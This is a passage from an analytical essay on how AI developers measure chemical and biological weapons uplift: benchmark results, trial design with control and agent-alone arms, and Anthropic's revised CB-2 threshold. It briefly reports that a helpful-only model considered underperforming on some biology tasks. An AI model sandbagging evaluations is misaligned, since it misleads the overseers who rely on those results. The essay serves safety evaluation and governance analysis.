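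| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The tasks no longer separate Anthropic's models well. Opus 4 had already passed the 0.80 mark on one of them in May 2025, and Mythos 5.1, a much later model, scored lower than Mythos Preview on the second task.

The scores also look more alarming than the results of the protocol trial. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 here, but every protocol it wrote alone in that trial had at least three critical failures. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other. A design that scores 0.94 could still be useless if the remaining 6% includes a single fatal error. Anthropic also reports the highest score across several versions of the model, which is reasonable for estimating the upper limit of its ability but makes the score a poor guide to a typical run.

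### Eight runs against 57 people

Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, supplied Anthropic with a test with a larger human comparison. The agent gets a small set of RNA sequences, each with an experimental measurement, but no explanation of what the measurement means. It has to predict the measurements for other sequences and then design new sequences that score as high as possible. Dyno has not published the data, so the agent can't find the answers online.

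Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model gets two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and makes eight attempts.

Anthropic set two thresholds in advance. A model passes the first if its average score beats the 75th percentile of human participants, and the second if its average beats the best participant. Mythos Preview passed the first threshold on both prediction and design and exceeded the 90th percentile on prediction, as did Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Mythos Preview did not pass the second threshold on either task. One of Mythos 5.1's eight runs beat the best participant's prediction score.

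The model's average, above the 90th percentile, is much stronger evidence of its skill than its one top-scoring run. Even if the model's runs were no better than the people's attempts, one of the eight would have the highest of the 65 scores about 12% of the time. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 matches the top people in this job market on such tasks, which is fair for prediction work lasting two or three hours.

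### How a budget decides who wins

The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision worried that this comparison understates what the model can do, because they estimated that the people had two to ten times more resources. They priced a million tokens at $50 and an hour of a specialist's time at $150 to $250. Two to three hours of work then costs $300 to $750, which is six to 15 times the price of a million tokens and somewhat higher than the reviewers' estimate. In November Anthropic charged $40 for a million output tokens from Fable 5.2, which would make the ratio higher still.

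The objection is correct about money, but the two sides had roughly equal hours, and the model had far more text. A million tokens is several hundred thousand words, more than anyone could read and write in three hours. Eight runs at $50 each cost $400, about as much as one person's attempt. Someone who could identify the best run would get the best of eight for that price, while Anthropic's marks use the average.

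Even with an agreed unit, the size of the budget can determine whether an agent or a person scores higher. Suppose the agent works quickly but soon stops improving, while the person starts slowly and continues to improve. The scores in this table are invented.

| | After 2 hours | After 8 hours | After 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| Person | 35 | 60 | 80 |

The agent would do far better than an expert in a two-hour test, but far worse in a 40-hour one. Each result would be correct for its time limit. An attacker may have months, so a short test is a better measure of how quickly an agent does a small piece of work than of whether it can replace an expert on a project.

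Anthropic's results don't show whether a larger budget alone would have helped Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran the task with 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But in those runs the model also received eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. The reports, the extra budget or both could have caused the improvement, and Anthropic rightly does not compare these runs with the people's results. Running the larger budget without the reports would show how much the budget matters. If scores were still rising at two million tokens, the reviewers would be right that the standard test underestimates the model.

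### A rival and a control arm

The people in ABC-Bench and the Dyno task provide a human baseline, which is easy to confuse with a control arm. Researchers compare the agent's performance with the baseline. They usually recruit experts for it, because beating experts is more informative than beating beginners. A baseline doesn't have to be human. In another Dyno task, on a harmless virus used in gene therapy, Anthropic compares its models with a specialised protein model.

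A control arm shows how the people with the agent would have performed without it, so in a trial about novices the controls must be novices too. They should also have any free software that can do the task.

On the robot task, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.00 and the experts 0.20. The gap of 0.80 is roughly A − H for experts, in the notation of the first section. The experts did not have the agent, so their uplift is unknown. It would have been 0.80 if they had submitted the agent's script unchanged, or 0.30 if they had rewritten parts of it and scored 0.50.

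A high agent-alone score is evidence of possible uplift, because a person who hands over the task and uses the result should get about the same score. As with OpenAI's question sets, however, the person has to describe the task well and might have managed without the agent. The agent must also agree to help, and several models in ABC-Bench refused. On ABC-Bench's first task, dedicated design software might have raised the experts' scores considerably, so the agents' lead over people with ordinary tools may be much smaller than the published gap.

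Liu and colleagues conclude that agents' expert-level performance is "lowering the expertise barrier for misuse". That inference is plausible, but their study included no novices. Cai (2025), who worked on ABC-Bench, is more careful in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Cai explains that SecureBio designs each test to measure one specific capability, and says that models could provide uplift to novices.

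In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices attempted ABC-Bench using older models. The models helped them greatly on one task and not at all on another, so uplift can vary widely between tasks in the same benchmark.

Repeating that trial with a current agent would be fairly cheap, because a program does the grading. At the rate Liu and colleagues paid, paying 60 people to attempt one task each would cost $12,000. If their scores varied as much as the experts' did on the first task, two groups of 30 would be enough to detect an uplift of about 0.3.

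## How the cases compare and how to tell the person's contribution from the agent's

The table lists the main tests published between February 2025 and November 2026. The agent-alone column applies only to tests that had participants.

| Case | Who did the task | AI's tools | Control arm | Agent-alone arm | Sample | Graded product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep research, Feb 2025 | agent | web browsing | no | does not apply | six question sets | answers |
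| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | person | search, Research mode | yes | no | 8 to 10 per group | acquisition plan |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025, specialists | person | browser, terminal, connectors | no | no | 7 people | specialists' own ratings |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025, quizzes | person | the same, with safeguards | yes | no | 33 to 48 per group | long answers |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | person | not stated | yes | no | 10 with the model, 11 without | virology protocol |
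| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026, creative biology | person | search | yes | no | 20 people | reports on new workflows |
| Novices on screen, Feb 2026 | person | chat models, Deep Research once an hour | yes | partly, mostly single prompts | 57 people | answers and code |
| Novices in the laboratory, Feb 2026 | person | models from three developers | yes | no | 77 with AI, 76 without | laboratory results |
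| Mythos Preview, Apr 2026, protocol | person, agent | search and research tools, more for the agent | yes | yes | 12 people, 5 agent runs, 6 controls | virology protocol |
| Mythos Preview, Apr 2026, scenario | person | search | no | no details | 10 people | scenario |
| Mythos 5, June 2026, scenario | team of three | search and research tools | no | no | 5 teams | scenario |
| Mythos 5, June 2026, chemistry | person | not stated | yes | no | 7 with the model, 3 without | chemical plan |
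| Mythos 5 and 5.1, June and Sept 2026, crops | pair | not stated | no | no | 6 pairs, then 5 | crop-protection plan |
| Mythos 5.2, Nov 2026 | team | not stated | no | no | 16 people in each of two scenarios | reports |
| ABC-Bench, 2026 | agent | code, web search on two tasks | no | does not apply | 8 models, ten runs per task | DNA designs, robot code |
| RAND's software test, 2026 | agent | web access, specialised programs | no | does not apply | 7 models | choice and use of programs |

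People worked with an AI in 13 of these 16 cases. Eight of the 13 had a control arm, but only the protocol trial of Mythos Preview had a full agent-alone arm. Three cases used teams, which are closer than individuals to the well-resourced attackers CB-2 covers, but none of the three had a control arm, so they can't measure uplift.

The two novice trials and OpenAI's quizzes had the most participants, but all three tested models from 2025. The groups that tested 2026 models had at most 20 people each. None of the cases compares a chat model with an agent built on the same model, so none measures the gain from agency, T − C.

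The trials cover chemistry least. Only one concerned chemical weapons, and it had three controls. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had two chemical weapons experts probe the model but reported no chemical trial. Yet Anthropic reported that the experts who probed Mythos 5 rated its help in chemistry at or near a specialist's level, higher than the median rating in biology.

### Who runs trials with people

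Nine of the 13 cases with people come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, and "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

The index apparently left out older models, because OpenAI had run such a trial with GPT-4 in January 2024. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students worked with or without the model, and those who had it did slightly but not significantly better. The index is also more than a year old, so the other companies may have run trials since.

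Independent researchers have partly filled the gap for Google DeepMind. Both novice trials included its models, and the on-screen trial also included its Deep Research agent. The laboratory trial included no models from Meta or xAI.

Missing trials matter more when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta and DeepSeek have done. McCaslin and colleagues point out that such releases are often irreversible. If a later trial found a large uplift, the developer could not add safeguards to copies people had already downloaded.

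### Four groups on one task

To attribute a result to the person or the agent, researchers need all four scores from the first section (people with the internet, people with a chat model, people with an agent, and the agent alone), with the same underlying model in the three groups that use AI. All four groups should also get the same time and budget.

Equal time is easy to arrange, but it is less clear what an equal budget would be. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* uses prices of about $200 an hour for a specialist and $50 for a million tokens. At those prices, 16 hours of a biologist's work costs $3,200, which would buy 64 million tokens. An agent with that many tokens could probably write many protocols, and it would do very well if someone could pick the best one. That result would show how cheap the agent is, but not whether a person improves its work.

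A better rule is to give the agent alone the same 16 hours and as many tokens as participants use with it. Researchers can add a few runs with a much larger budget to estimate what a well-funded attacker could get.

The agent-alone group is the cheapest to add. If each run used five million tokens, ten runs would cost $2,500, plus the graders' time. Paying twelve more biologists for 16 hours each would cost about $38,000, before recruitment and grading.

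The chat-model group is more expensive because detecting a 10-point difference takes nearly 30 people per group. At the same rate of pay, two groups of 30 would cost about $190,000. A large AI company can easily afford this, so time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often test models and report the results under intense time pressure before a release. An outside group could run this comparison after the release, since how much agency adds will still matter for the next model.

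### Counting what the person did

To see how people changed the agent's work, researchers need to record each time a participant set a goal, corrected an error or rejected the agent's output, and whether doing so improved the work.

One fairly simple method is to grade both the agent's first complete draft and the participant's final version. Suppose the draft has five critical failures, and the participant fixes two and introduces one. The final version has four, so the participant reduced the total by one. The two corrections and the new mistake are worth reporting separately, because they show that this person can catch serious errors but also overrules correct work.

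Comparing two versions from the same person is also more precise than comparing separate groups. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 failures and draft and final scores correlate at 0.8, the 95% interval for the average change across twelve people is about ±0.6 failures. That is about half the uncertainty in Anthropic's comparison of twelve biologists with five agent runs.

This comparison measures how participants edit the agent's first draft but not how they set its goals, because the draft already depends on how they described the task. It also doesn't work for participants who make many small requests and never get a complete draft from the agent. Researchers would have to read the logs of those sessions, which takes much longer than collecting them.

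The novice trials came closest to this, because they saved participants' chats and notes. Anthropic reports that experts who tested Mythos 5 repeatedly made the model revise or retract optimistic plans, and that its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. It has not published counts, and it would be useful to know how many corrections a typical plan needed.

Some of what a person can contribute requires no knowledge of biology. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, which models do alone, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, lower than Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewards. Anyone working with the model could have asked for more detail.

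On a small fraction of biology tasks, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 also considered refusing or underperforming. Anthropic doubts this affected the company's conclusions, but a participant who noticed a weak answer could ask again, while an agent working alone would submit it. In both examples people would beat the agent without knowing anything it didn't, so researchers should log requests like these separately from scientific corrections.

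### Separating skill with AI from skill in biology

Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5 seem to conflict on how much the user's skill matters. In chemistry, it found that the model gave more capability to people who had more scientific expertise or were better at drawing out its abilities. In the crop exercise, it suggested that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. Both could be true, because the fields differed and every generalist had a PhD and worked with an AI specialist. But the published results can't show which kind of skill made the difference.

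A trial could separate the two by recruiting four kinds of people:

- biologists with long experience of language models
- biologists without it
- experienced users of language models who are not biologists
- people with neither skill

All 40 people, ten of each kind, would use the same agent on the same task. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the effect of either skill would extend about 10 points either side of the estimate, because each comparison uses all 40 people. Two separate trials of 20 people each would give intervals of about 14 points either side.

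Finding out whether one skill can replace the other is harder. That depends on whether experience with AI helps non-biologists more than it helps biologists, and the interval for this difference is about ±19 points. A trial of forty people could therefore detect only a very large effect. Paying them would cost at most $128,000 at the rate above, and probably less, since half would not be biologists.

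The biologists may also differ from the others in age or motivation, because researchers can't randomly assign a PhD. They can, however, randomly assign some skill with AI by training half of the participants. If Active Site had given its four hours of language-model training to only half of the AI group, it could have estimated how much the training helped at no extra cost, although the main comparison would then have included less skilled users.

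No case has varied skill with AI in this way. The crop exercises varied only the biologists' specialities, and RAND, which had no participants, varied the biological detail in its prompts.

### What a reporting standard reveals

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM mainly for question sets and other automated tests, and put preliminary guidance on uplift trials in an appendix. The standard assesses how clearly a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still do well on it. Most items on the main checklist also make sense for trials with people, and the table applies some of them to two of Anthropic's trials.

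| Checklist item | Mythos Preview, protocol trial | Mythos 5, crop exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to a threat | explained | explained |
| Result that would cause concern | fewer than 1.8 critical failures | none given |
| Who the graders were | not described | independent experts, number not given |
| Agreement between graders | not given | not given, except a range of time estimates |
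| Model version | an earlier helpful-only snapshot | the final model |
| Performance | average, best result and sample sizes | ranking of the pairs, no scores |
| Other testing conditions | an older model and the agent alone | none |

The protocol trial does considerably better, and its main gap is the graders.

Some omissions are reasonable. STREAM calls for an example question and answer, but publishing one for a weapons-related task could be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show such details to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the model report.

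A developer could satisfy every item on the main checklist and still leave readers unable to tell the person's contribution from the agent's. The checklist covers how the developer got the best performance from the model, but not how much of a participant's submission the model wrote. For trials with agents, I would add the agent's score when it works alone, the hours and tokens each group used, how often people used each tool, and how the final submissions differed from the agent's drafts. Developers can collect most of this automatically in logs.

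### Which design answers which threshold

The wording of a threshold determines which groups a trial needs. OpenAI's High threshold covers help to novices, while its Critical threshold includes a process that the AI completes without human intervention.

| Threshold | Question | Groups needed | Closest case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1 | Does the AI help people with basic training create a known threat? | novices with and without the agent, and the agent alone | the two novice trials, mostly with chat models |
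| CB-2 until May 2026 | Does it significantly help expert-backed teams? | such teams with and without the model | none, since the teams with Mythos 5 had no control arm |
| CB-2 since May 2026 | Can it replace a world-leading specialist? | generalist teams with the model, and both generalist and specialist teams with 2023 tools | the crop exercises, in which every team had the model |
| The automated part of OpenAI's Critical | Can the AI do the whole process without people? | the agent alone, connected to equipment | Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory work |

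A trial with novices is the most direct test for the High and CB-1 thresholds. An uplift trial is unsuitable for the automated part of the Critical threshold, which concerns what an agent can do on its own.

The 2023 tools come from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Under a strict reading, the control teams should therefore have a chat model from that year, such as GPT-4. Giving them one would probably make little difference, because the gains in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial were small.

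In the crop exercises, the specialists also had the current model, so the generalists had to meet a higher standard than the threshold requires. For example, if specialists scored 60 with 2023 tools and 85 with the new model, and generalists scored 65 with the new model, an exercise like Frontier Design's would show the generalists 20 points behind, even though they had outscored specialists using 2023 tools.

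The generalists' results in June and September are therefore a slightly stronger sign of CB-2 than the rankings suggest, if the model did not make the specialists worse. The evidence still comes from only 11 pairs on one harmless planning task.

### Did Anthropic correct CB-2 or raise it?

Until May 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 26 May, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. With its help, a well-resourced team would have to be able to go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In the footnotes' examples, the team has millions of dollars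 and recent PhDs from top universities, and the specialists number in the hundreds.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the old wording was too broad. In April, it wrote that under "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, simply by making people more productive. A search engine would arguably meet that standard too. Anthropic also argued that CB-2 would be meaningless if it meant the same as CB-1. It had been testing for something like constant access to a world-leading expert, and said in April that it would probably revise the policy to match.

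Anthropic (2026) wrote in its change log that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". A clause from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, describes the change as a clarification of the earlier threshold's intent. One part of the definition also became stricter on Anthropic, because the current policy covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, which includes less destructive weapons than the old policy did.

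Critics can point to Anthropic's later judgment, in June, that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". In ordinary English that is significant help, well beyond general productivity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. The old wording would have made it much harder to place Mythos 5 below CB-2.

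The standard is even harder to meet because a model must cover the whole process. A model could replace specialists at several stages and still fall short because it was weak at one. Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, may be an example.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries about looking only at that one. He also objects to how developers change their commitments to act when a model reaches a certain level. Such a commitment loses much of its value if the company can redefine the level as a model approaches it. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a commitment, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending. He still thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made what seem like good release decisions so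 far.

Anthropic was right that the old wording needed fixing, and it had announced the problem before Mythos 5 came out. But the new wording also excludes a case that the old wording covered. Suppose again that specialist teams would score 60 with 2023 tools and 85 with the model, while generalist teams would go from 30 to 50. The model helps both kinds of team a great deal, but it doesn't replace the specialists, because generalists using it still score below 60. This is roughly what Anthropic believes about Mythos 5.

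The change in wording has had less practical effect than it suggests. For a CB-2 model, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, and it did much the same for Fable 5 by adding classifiers that restrict advanced biology.

The larger difference concerns the theft of model weights. Anthropic recommends that the developer of a CB-2 model be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, but it does not promise to meet this standard on its own. In the Mythos 5 card, it wrote that a sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of getting the model's capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. If Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 in CB-2, it would have released the model without meeting its own recommendation for the industry.

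Anthropic could have kept the old question and defined "significantly", for example as a minimum increase in the share of expert teams whose plans graders judge feasible, compared with teams that have only 2023 tools. It could still add this threshold as a separate warning level below CB-2. Testing it would require a control arm, which every team exercise so far has lacked.
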